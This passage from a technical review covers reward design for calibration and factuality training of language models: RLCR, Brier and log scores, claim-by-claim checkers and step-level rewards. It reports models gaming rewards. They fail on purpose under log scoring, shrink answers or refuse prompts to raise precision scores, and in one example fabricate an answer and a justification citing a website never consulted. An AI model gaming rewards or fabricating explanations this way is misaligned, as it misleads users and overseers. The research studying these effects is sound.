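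### Why the log score fails

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule. It gives ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a designer adds the same one-point bonus for correctness, a model that states its true probability earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.2 the entropy is about 0.50, so the model's best honest attempt earns about −0.30. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns ln 1 = 0. The model therefore gains by failing on purpose, and this remains true until its chance of being right reaches about 65%.

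Damani and colleagues proved that, at any stated confidence q, the bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the extra calibration penalty that a correct answer receives compared with a wrong one. Under the Brier score, that difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. No fixed bonus is enough under the log score, because the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

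They also showed the failure in a small experiment. A model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was never correct. Under the log reward, it learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. Under the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

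Damani and colleagues saw no such collapse with the log reward on ordinary factual questions. But in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found models failing selectively on realistic data sets under rewards that permit it. They also showed that the Brier reward is safe only if the calibration term has no more weight than the correctness term. If it has twice the weight, an honest attempt earns 2p² − p on average, and a deliberate error is better whenever p is below 0.5.

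A reward can penalise confident errors without limit and still make honest effort optimal. Tan and colleagues describe one that gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The log score's problem is its unlimited penalty on correct answers given with low confidence.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with the untrained model and with a reward for correctness alone, on the kind of question used in training and on other benchmarks.

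| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, similar tasks | ECE, similar tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
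| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training on correctness alone worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on these tasks, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.21).

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

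The RLCR model was better calibrated on average, but not on every dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, both models were right about 91% of the time, but the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.30, against 0.09 for the correctness-only model. The correctness-only model states 85% to 100% confidence in every answer, which happened to match its accuracy on this dataset. The RLCR model's confidence was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

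In theory, the calibration term does not reduce accuracy, but in later runs it did. Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the mathematics training in *RL-ARC*, and RLCR scored 54.8% on their benchmarks, compared with 56.9% for the correctness reward. With a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the scores were 52.1% and 59.5% respectively. The proof describes the best possible policy, which a finite training run may not reach.

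### Letting the user set the threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance's Seed laboratory and two universities, tried to train one model to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt (*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*). For each question, they drew a threshold t at random and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match it. But the model barely changed its refusal rate with the threshold, and declined too many questions even at t = 0, when wrong answers carried no penalty.

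They then moved the threshold out of the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence q, and a program replaces the answer with "I don't know" if q is below the user's threshold t. For training, they used the form of the fixed-penalty reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. They averaged this reward over every t from 0 to 1. A correct answer then earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², which is the RLCR reward, so training on RLCR is equivalent to training on all thresholds at once with equal weight on each.

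Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems. They measured the benefit of abstaining by taking the ratio of correct to wrong answers averaged over all thresholds, dividing it by the ratio when the model always answers, and taking the logarithm. The small model scored 0.802 with the RLCR reward and 0.806 in a variant where it states a confidence for each step, while GPT-5 scored 0.207.

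This gain is relative to each model's own starting point, and GPT-5 started much higher, with 68% of its answers correct against 39.5% for the small model. If the logarithms are natural, the small model ends up with about 1.5 correct answers for each wrong one, and GPT-5 with about 2.6. GPT-5 also had a slightly lower calibration error (0.160 against 0.177, on a smoothed version of ECE), but the small model was clearly better at ranking its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.71.

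Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence estimate that the model does not have to write out. The reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is for correctness, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is correct. The critic's calibration error was only 0.061 on BeyondAIME, but it was 0.665 on SimpleQA, whose factual questions differ from the problems the critic was trained on. The confidence that the RLCR-trained model stated in words had an error of 0.459 on SimpleQA.

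### Training the confidence separately, or adding a second one

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score but avoids its usual danger, which is that a model can improve its reward by choosing a worse answer. The model first answers the question, then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. The formula keeps the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

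On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this training cut the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and left accuracy at 63.1%. Without further training, ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115. ECE didn't improve on CommonsenseQA (0.282 before and 0.293 after), though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A probe on the model's activations did slightly better on TriviaQA but worse on both other sets.

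The separation protects accuracy but can't raise it. Damani and colleagues tested a similar design, in which they first trained a model with the correctness reward, then used a Brier reward to train only its analysis and confidence. Its accuracy was 62.0%, within a fraction of a point of RLCR's, but its ECE was worse, at 0.08 compared with RLCR's 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.25 compared with 0.21 elsewhere. They suspect that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

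RL-ARC keeps the joint training but trains the model to state two numbers, a confidence a in its answer and a confidence c in its reasoning. Lee and Lee take the RLCR reward for a and subtract a multiple of (a − c)² when the answer is correct, or of c² when it is wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, this recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost in mathematics (56.5%, against 54.8% for RLCR). ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.18 in mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other tasks.

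The combined reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both multiples are 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximises its average reward by stating an answer confidence of 40%. Rewarding understatement could help models that overstate their confidence on unfamiliar questions, which may explain part of the improvement. Lee and Lee's ablation fits this explanation. On other tasks, the penalty on wrong answers alone gave an ECE of 0.15, while the term for correct answers alone gave 0.21, no better than RLCR.

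### When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose a model states with 95% confidence the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. Checking against an answer key reveals the mistake even if all the model's samples agree. The model's reward is about −0.90, whereas the same wrong answer with 50% confidence would earn −0.25. If some rollouts state less confidence in this answer than others, training reinforces the less confident ones. But if every rollout gives the same answer with 95% confidence, the question provides no training signal for GRPO. If the answer key contains the myth, training reinforces the error.

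None of these experiments isolates popular misconceptions, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the underlying problem in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers also came with high confidence. They also proved that if a model gives one confidence value with probability 1 − ε, the total size of the training signal on its choice of value is at most 2ε, however bad that value is, so a model that almost always says 95% is slow to learn to say anything else.

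When they ran RLCR on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. But when Damani and colleagues trained the same model on HotpotQA, its AUROC on other tasks rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so the problem varies in severity.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and score each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A response's target confidence is the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that were correct. If the model repeats a misconception all 50 times, the target is zero. They then balance the number of examples with low and high targets, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses. This improved calibration and the separation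 of right from wrong answers for five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy. The model must still recognise misconceptions that were absent from its training, and the reward does not guarantee that it can.

### A calibrated guess is still a guess

Calibration doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. One SimpleQA question is who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and wrote in its analysis that the society's website has no information on the winner, although it had not looked at any website. The lower confidence helps a reader who sees it, but the model still made up the answer and part of its explanation for doubting it.

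On SimpleQA, RLCR reduced expected calibration error from 0.81 to 0.34, while accuracy fell from 13.5% to 12.1%. Wu and colleagues trained a small model only on mathematics, and its calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.82 to 0.46, while its accuracy fell from 6.2% to 5.8%. They describe this calibration as comparable to that of frontier models, and it is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's error of 0.45, but GPT-5's was 0.10. Training on mathematics made the small model less overconfident on factual questions, but it was still far too confident. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that if it answered only when its stated confidence was at least 50%, it would still answer at least 40% of the questions wrongly.

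### Questions with several right answers

RLCR trains a model to predict whether the checker will accept its answer. If a question has several correct answers but the key lists only one, this training favours low confidence even in a correct answer, if the model can predict that the key is incomplete. A complete key removes that problem, but a single answer with a confidence score still leaves out the alternatives, which matter in tasks such as medical diagnosis.

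Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses each, a model rewarded for correct answers alone had an error of 0.13 in its implied confidence that at least one diagnosis was right. Adding the calibration term reduced this error to 0.02. The three answers also covered more of the accepted diagnoses than three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis listed was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model.

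The method did worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, which have one right answer that the model often cannot find. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, which left no allowance for all three answers being wrong, even though fewer than 30% of its sets of answers contained the right one. The ECE of its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR.

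### Long answers

A reader learns little from a single confidence score for a biography with 30 claims. Even if each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all 30 are right only about 21% of the time. An accurate score would be low for almost every biography, and the reader couldn't tell from it which claims to doubt.

Wu and colleagues had their model attach a confidence to every step of a mathematical solution, so that an interface could highlight steps whose confidence was below the user's threshold. During training they knew only whether the final answer was correct, not whether each step was, so they combined the step confidences into one number and applied the RLCR reward to that.

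How the step confidences are combined matters. If they are multiplied, a wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step gets an overall confidence of 11%, which looks suitably low even though each step is overconfident. If the overall confidence is instead the lowest step confidence, the model has to give some step 11% to reach 11% overall, which encourages it to find the weak point. With GPT-5 judging the steps, AUROC was 0.79 for the minimum and 0.74 for the product, compared with 0.62 before training and 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version that used the minimum still had a higher calibration error than Gemini, at 0.26 against 0.13.

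This shortcut works only if the final answer reliably indicates whether the steps before it are correct. A biography has no final answer, and a wrong birth year in its first sentence needn't affect anything later. Tan and colleagues mention a method that instead attaches a confidence to each sentence and applies a log reward according to whether that sentence is factually correct. If designers also use this reward to train what the model writes, the model can increase its reward by writing only obviously true or obviously false sentences, so they must also reward useful content. The method also requires checking whether every sentence is correct, which no answer key can do for open-ended text.

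## Rewards that check a long answer against sources, claim by claim

A program can score a long answer, such as a biography, by splitting it into small claims, comparing each with a source such as Wikipedia, and turning the results into a reward. The reward can apply to the whole answer, to the words that state each claim, or to the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

### From a biography to a score

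Suppose a model writes: "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951. He is a cellist who studied at Juilliard and Harvard. He is the most moving performer of his generation." A language model first splits this into atomic claims, each stating a single fact:

1. Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris.
2. Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951.
3. Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist.
4. Yo-Yo Ma studied at Juilliard.
5. Yo-Yo Ma studied at Harvard.
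6. Yo-Yo Ma is the most moving performer of his generation.

*MaxIM* (2026), a project on summarisation, instructs the model that extracts claims to replace pronouns with names, because nobody can check "he studied at Harvard" without knowing who "he" is. But an extractor that rewords claims could also correct them, for example by changing a wrong birth year of 1951 to the true 1955, and the error would then go unchecked. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore has its extractor copy claims word for word.

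The program then retrieves evidence for each claim, such as the passage of Ma's Wikipedia article that gives his date of birth. A checking model decides whether the evidence implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither, a task known as natural language inference. Here it should find claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 supported and claim 2 contradicted. Claim 6 is an opinion, so no source can settle it. Checking models also make mistakes, which cause training to reward the wrong claims.

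The usual way to combine the verdicts is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. The biography scores 4/6 (67%) if the opinion counts as an unsupported claim, and 4/5 (80%) if the extractor leaves it out.

Rewarding precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, encourages a model to be brief. Suppose evidence supports s of an answer's n claims, and the model could add another claim that has probability p of being right. The expected precision becomes (s + p)/(n + 1), which is higher than s/n only if p > s/n. If the rest of the answer is 90% accurate, adding a claim with an 85% chance of being right lowers the expected reward. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by stating only its surest claim. A reward of 1 for an answer with no unsupported claims, and 0 otherwise, also favours short answers, since each new claim multiplies the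 chance of success by p. If supported claims instead earn +1 each and unsupported ones −1, the model gains by adding any claim that is more than 50% likely to be right, however trivial. Designers therefore often add terms for detail or relevance. Researchers at Meta combined both with precision in a 2025 reward.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three checking methods recur in this research, which differ in which claims they count and where the evidence comes from. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, extracts every atomic claim and compares it with Wikipedia. In the version Tian and colleagues used for training, GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and a much smaller model, a Llama-1-7B fine-tuned for fact-checking, judged them. This takes little compute, but it works only for subjects Wikipedia covers well.

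SAFE checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. Google DeepMind researchers published it in 2024, together with a set of questions called LongFact. A language model rewrites each claim to be self-contained, drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, then runs several searches for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it. SAFE can therefore check claims about subjects that have no Wikipedia article, but it requires many more model calls and its sources are less uniform.

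VeriScore, also from 2024, uses search results too, but extracts only claims that evidence could verify. It leaves out opinions, advice and hypothetical statements, which make up much of what chatbots write outside biographies. The praise in the Yo-Yo Ma example would probably lower the FActScore but not the VeriScore.

SAFE and VeriScore can also give credit for the amount of correct information. They combine precision with a form of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. With K = 8, the five factual claims about Ma have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, and the harmonic mean of the two is 0.62. But K sets only the number of claims, so a biography of Ma that never mentioned the cello could still score well. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that claim-checking protocols score what a model includes, not what a full answer ought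 to contain.

### Preference pairs made by a fact-checker

In 2023, Tian and colleagues made early use of such scores in FactTune, which built DPO pairs automatically. They based some pairs on FActScore and others on how well a model's own answers to a question about each claim agreed. The question has to be precise, because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might sometimes answer "cello" and sometimes "basketball", which would look like ignorance about the instrument.

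They compared the results with those of Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. For models with 7 billion parameters, the table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer and the share of facts that were wrong.

| Training | Biographies: correct / wrong | Error rate | Medical answers: correct / wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 36.5% |
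| RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 25.2% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 36.4% |
| Pairs from Wikipedia checks | 17.1 / 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 21.7% |
| Pairs from self-consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 29.6% |

Training on preference pairs built by checking claims against Wikipedia reduced the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions, compared with RLHF. Training on pairs based on the model's self-consistency also reduced the error rate, but the resulting model's biographies contained about a third fewer correct facts than those from the Wikipedia-trained model.

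The comparison somewhat favours FactTune, because Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant, whereas the FactTune models were trained on the same two kinds of prompt that the test used, though about different people and conditions. Training Llama-2-Chat itself on the automatic pairs gives a fairer measure of what they add. With Wikipedia checks, this lowered its error rate from 25.2% to 16.9% on biographies and from 36.4% to 31.8% on medical questions.

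The test also used the same checker as the training, so the models might have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more accurate. To find out, Tian and colleagues paid people to check answers from Llama-1 against Wikipedia. By their count, accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, almost the same gain that FActScore measured. But GPT-4 rated the trained model less conversational in 31 of 40 cases.

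### Giving credit to the right sentence

A preference pair labels each answer as a whole. If the biography with the wrong birth year is still the better of the two, DPO raises the probability of the wrong year along with the rest of the answer. It also lowers the probability of any true sentence in the rejected answer.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed these misdirected signals. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so the DPO formula splits into one term per sentence. Let ℓ(s) be the log of the ratio between the new and the starting model's probabilities for sentence s, given the text before it. Training then minimises

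−log σ( β · Σ ℓ(s) over correct sentences in y⁺ − β · Σ ℓ(s) over false sentences in y⁻ )

and ignores all other sentences. The mask works on whole sentences, so in the Yo-Yo Ma biography it would skip "born in Paris" together with "in 1951".

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on about 8,000 questions, with a model called ANAH-v2 labelling each sentence. On 177 new questions, also graded by ANAH-v2, the share of sentences without hallucinations rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with the mask. According to FActScore, which was not used in training, the share of correct facts rose only from 19.4% to 23.4% with ordinary DPO and to 25.6% with the mask. The mask helps on both measures, but most of the gain comes from DPO.

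On biographies, a task absent from the training data, factual precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The model became more accurate partly by writing less: wrong facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

With the same number of preference pairs, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a better score (69.0%) than three questions on each of 894 topics (65.0%). Giving the model a reference document while it wrote the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones, made the trained model worse than the original, at 39.4%. The preferred answers were then no longer ones the model would have written from memory. FLAME, an earlier factuality-training project, had the same problem.

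Gu and colleagues believe that the training changes the model's knowledge, not just its choice among answers it could already give. When they took the best of 256 answers to each question, the original model scored 81.0% and the trained one 94.1%, so more sampling did not close the gap. A simpler explanation is that the trained model may leave out doubtful statements, which would also produce more answers with perfect scores. In the main test, it wrote about a quarter fewer sentences than the original.

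The mask still depends on answers collected before training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, instead scored fresh rollouts with a method called RLFH. The model being trained is its own checker. It splits each sentence of its answer into statements, reads retrieved Wikipedia passages, and labels every statement correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged but wrong, or wrong. "Vague" covers statements that the passages can neither confirm nor refute. It also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5. The reward for truthfulness is

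r = α · f(verdict) · |g(informativeness)|

where f is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and g makes important statements count for more. A text-matching algorithm finds the place in the answer where the statement ends and puts the reward on that token, the small piece of text that the model produces at each step. PPO, the training algorithm, can then trace a penalty to the words that led up to it.

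A second reward discourages short or empty answers. For each sentence, this reward grows with the logarithm of the statements' total informativeness, so the first useful fact in a sentence adds more than the fifth.

Wen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on three data sets, one of them biographies. Rewarding smaller parts of an answer separately improved factual precision by a few points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9% before training, 64.7% with one reward that summed all the verdicts on an answer, 66.9% with a reward per sentence and 68.6% with a reward per statement. The order was the same for Qwen2.5-7B, but the range was smaller, from 63.8% to 66.8%.

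The effect on the amount of information varied by model. After training, Llama gave more correct facts per answer on HotpotQA (6.2, up from 4.6) and slightly fewer wrong ones. Qwen gave fewer of both, and it answered 59% of biography prompts, down from 73%.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model used as its own checker could come to approve its own errors. The retrieved passages limit this risk, because the model judges whether a text supports a statement instead of relying on its memory. A frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as a checker that changed during training. The two tied for Qwen, and the changing checker was one point better for Llama.

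A reworded statement can be hard to trace back to its place in the original text. *FARCA* (2026) has GPT-4o return each fact with the exact words that express it, and applies the verdict only to the tokens in those words. In the biography, such a system could penalise "in 1951" without penalising "in Paris".

### Why reasoning training can increase hallucination

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a reward for the final answer does not measure whether that reasoning is true. A model can start from a false premise, reach the correct answer by luck and receive full reward for the premise as well as the answer.

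*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compares models before and after reasoning training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers were truthful, against 45.2% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a hallucinated answer, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 51.8%. Li and Ng read 200 of the HaluEval questions that only DeepSeek-V3 got right and traced most of DeepSeek-R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

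Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation in three parts, for a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. First, training on hard questions is noisy because most updates carry no signal and a few carry a large one. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of the update is proportional to p(1 − p). This is close to zero when p is small, although Li and Ng describe it as extremely high. The variance relative to the squared average update does grow as p shrinks. It equals (1 − p)/p, which is 99 when p is 1%. Second, a model has to keep its outputs varied to find correct answers by chance, and varied outputs include more false ones. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives a reward of 0 every time, so nothing pushes it to change.

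These are real difficulties, but the experiments don't show that they cause the extra hallucinations. The second and third parts concern opposite problems, models that are too random and models that are too certain. Some of the largest increases also occurred in models that never went through this kind of reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and only 6.9% of its answers on TruthfulQA were truthful, against 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Noisy reward signals can't directly explain that. A simpler explanation, that the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning steps, fits the evidence at least as well.

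### Rewards on reasoning steps

Li and Ng's remedy, called FSPO, checks each sentence z of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the training question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise, so filler such as "Wait" costs nothing. With N sentences, the reward for the output is

R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (1/N) · Σ score(z)

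GRPO turns this into an advantage A for the whole output. FSPO then reverses the sign of A for sentences that the evidence contradicts when A is positive, and for sentences that it supports when A is negative. For example, if an output has an advantage of −0.8 but the evidence supports its sentence about a film's release date, the tokens in that sentence get +0.8.

The reversal changes the sign of the advantage but not its size, so a false sentence in an output only slightly better than its group's average gets only a slight penalty, however serious the error. If the advantage is zero, the sentence gets no penalty.

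The FSPO training set combined 2,000 questions that require several facts with 8,000 mathematics problems that used the answer reward alone. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%, its accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 35.7% to 75.5%. FSPO did better on mathematics and HaluEval than GRPO with the answer reward alone, and better than GRPO with the combined reward but no sign reversal. However, the HaluEval result measures whether the model recognises a false answer when shown one, which is easier than not writing one.

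*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines step checking with a reward for refusing to answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and checks them against a knowledge base. The share that pass this check, between 0 and 1, is one part of the reward. A correct final answer adds 2, a refusal adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Another point depends on the format. Leaving the other parts aside, a model with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average by answering, so refusing earns more when p is below two-thirds.

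Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Correct answers stayed at about 1.7%, or five questions. The model had learned to decline questions it would have got wrong. That is worthwhile, but a reward for refusals could achieve it without any fact-checking, and their tests of the reward's parts suggest that the reward for refusals was largely responsible.

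| Parts of the reward | SimpleQA: wrong / refused | Chinese SimpleQA: wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0% / 24.0% | 74.3% / 20.0% |
| Format and step facts | 80.7% / 17.3% | 75.3% / 17.3% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% / 37.3% | 41.0% / 55.0% |
| All three | 57.7% / 40.7% | 58.3% / 35.0% |

Checking the steps without rewarding refusals made wrong answers more common. Adding step checks to the other rewards lowered wrong answers by three percentage points (nine questions) on SimpleQA but raised them by 17 points on the Chinese version. The step reward alone produced the best scores on two reasoning benchmarks, but one, a mathematics competition, is very small.

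*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-ran several such methods and found that, on free-form prompts, only the part of KnowRL's reward that judged the answer provided any signal. The fact-checking part looked up Wikipedia pages by title, but a question has no title. The model also never produced the tags that the format reward required.

### A cheaper signal from word counts

Checking every sentence with a language model is slow. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, calculate that 100 training steps with three questions each, 16 rollouts per question and five sentences per rollout would require 24,000 checks. Their method, CorVer, instead uses a small model to find the subject and object of each sentence, and a search index to count how often the words for both occur near each other in Wikipedia. A count of 0 earns the sentence −0.2, a count of 1 to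 4 earns −0.1, 5 to 19 earns 0, and 20 or more earns +0.1. Each token receives its sentence's reward plus rewards for the final answer and the format.

The count measures the association between two things but ignores how they are related, so "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris" and "Yo-Yo Ma died in Paris" would score the same, whether or not they are true. Even so, when Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of 0 were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20.

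The experiments covered six models, trained on 6,621 short factual questions and tested without access to documents. Accuracy rose for every model on all five benchmarks. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average rose from 30.3% to 37.7%. It reached only about 32.6% when training left out the word counts, and about 35.5% when the counts were averaged over each answer instead of assigned to sentences. The word counts, though noisy, therefore account for most of the gain, and assigning them to sentences adds about 2.2 points. Training runs on two Qwen3 models took 1 hour 49 minutes on average, compared with about 10 hours for FSPO, 16 for KnowRL and 19 for RLFH.

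CorVer was also more accurate than those three methods, with FSPO second. KnowRL made all four models in the comparison less accurate than before training. But the test gives no credit for refusals, which KnowRL encourages, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods had different aims.

CorVer's reward penalises a refusal as much as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that a smaller share of the answers given are false. There is little direct evidence on hallucination. In the reasoning that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote for 1,000 HotpotQA questions, factual precision rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. The number of supported facts per response increased, but the number of unsupported facts stayed at about 0.25.

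### Checking against a supplied document

A reward that penalises intrinsic hallucination checks the answer only against the supplied document, even where the document is wrong. It therefore needs no search, and the checker must not use outside knowledge.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used almost the same reward for intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but gave the model in training a source text only for the intrinsic kind. For intrinsic hallucination, they took about 2,000 web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens, had a language model write a question about each, and gave the model in training both the question and the text. For extrinsic hallucination, they turned trivia questions into open-ended ones, such as a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain why people call him "The King of Clay".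 The checker was given search results for these questions, but the model in training had to answer without them.

The checker, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or in no need of support, as with a greeting. Its instructions are to treat a sentence as unsupported unless it can quote a passage that proves it. This is stricter than the reward of Chen and colleagues, which lets a claim pass if no retrieved text contradicts it. The reward is

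r = c − 0.2 · (format penalty) − 0.2 · (penalty for thin answers)

where c is 1 if no sentence fails and 0 otherwise. The penalty for thin answers runs from 0 for a rich answer to 1 for one that gives only the bare minimum.

Detail can therefore add at most 0.2 to the reward, while one unsupported sentence lowers it by 1. If each claim is 95% likely to pass, going from five claims to ten lowers the chance that all of them pass from 77% to 60%, and a full 0.2 for richness just about makes up for the drop. If each claim is 90% likely to pass, the chance falls from 59% to 35%, and the short answer is better. Refusing is safer still, because the checker's instructions don't require support for disclaimers, so a refusal could apparently earn 0.8.

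Wang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, and both behaved much as this calculation predicts. On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that supplies documents, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with every claim supported rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2. On LongFact questions, which come without documents, the share of fully correct answers rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On FActScore's biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but the trained model refused about 30% of the prompts, and the scoring counts a refusal as correct.

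Two of the rewards were meant to restore detail. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, but this barely changed the number of claims. The other rewarded it for making as many claims as the original model, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of all the variants.

They also tested whether to check the chain of thought. Checking all of it helped when the model had a document but hurt on LongFact, perhaps because the chain of thought included ideas that the model later rejected, and the checker counted these as false claims. As a compromise, they had the model summarise its reasoning and checked only the summary. Compared with checking the answer alone, this raised Qwen3-4B's share of correct claims on biographies from 52.2% to 75.7%, but lowered the share for the other model, MiMo-7B, from 32.7% to 27.2%.

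## How often automatic checkers are wrong

A fact-checking reward can pass a false claim or flag a true one. Researchers estimate how often each error happens by comparing the checker's verdicts with human verdicts on the same claims, although people make mistakes too.

### Checkers against human annotators

Min and colleagues tested several versions of FActScore on the biographies their freelancers had checked. For each of the three systems that wrote the biographies, at least one version came within two percentage points of the accuracy the freelancers found. But an average can be nearly right even when many verdicts are wrong, because false claims that pass cancel out true ones that get flagged. Tossing a coin for every claim would give a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the freelancers' figure for InstructGPT.

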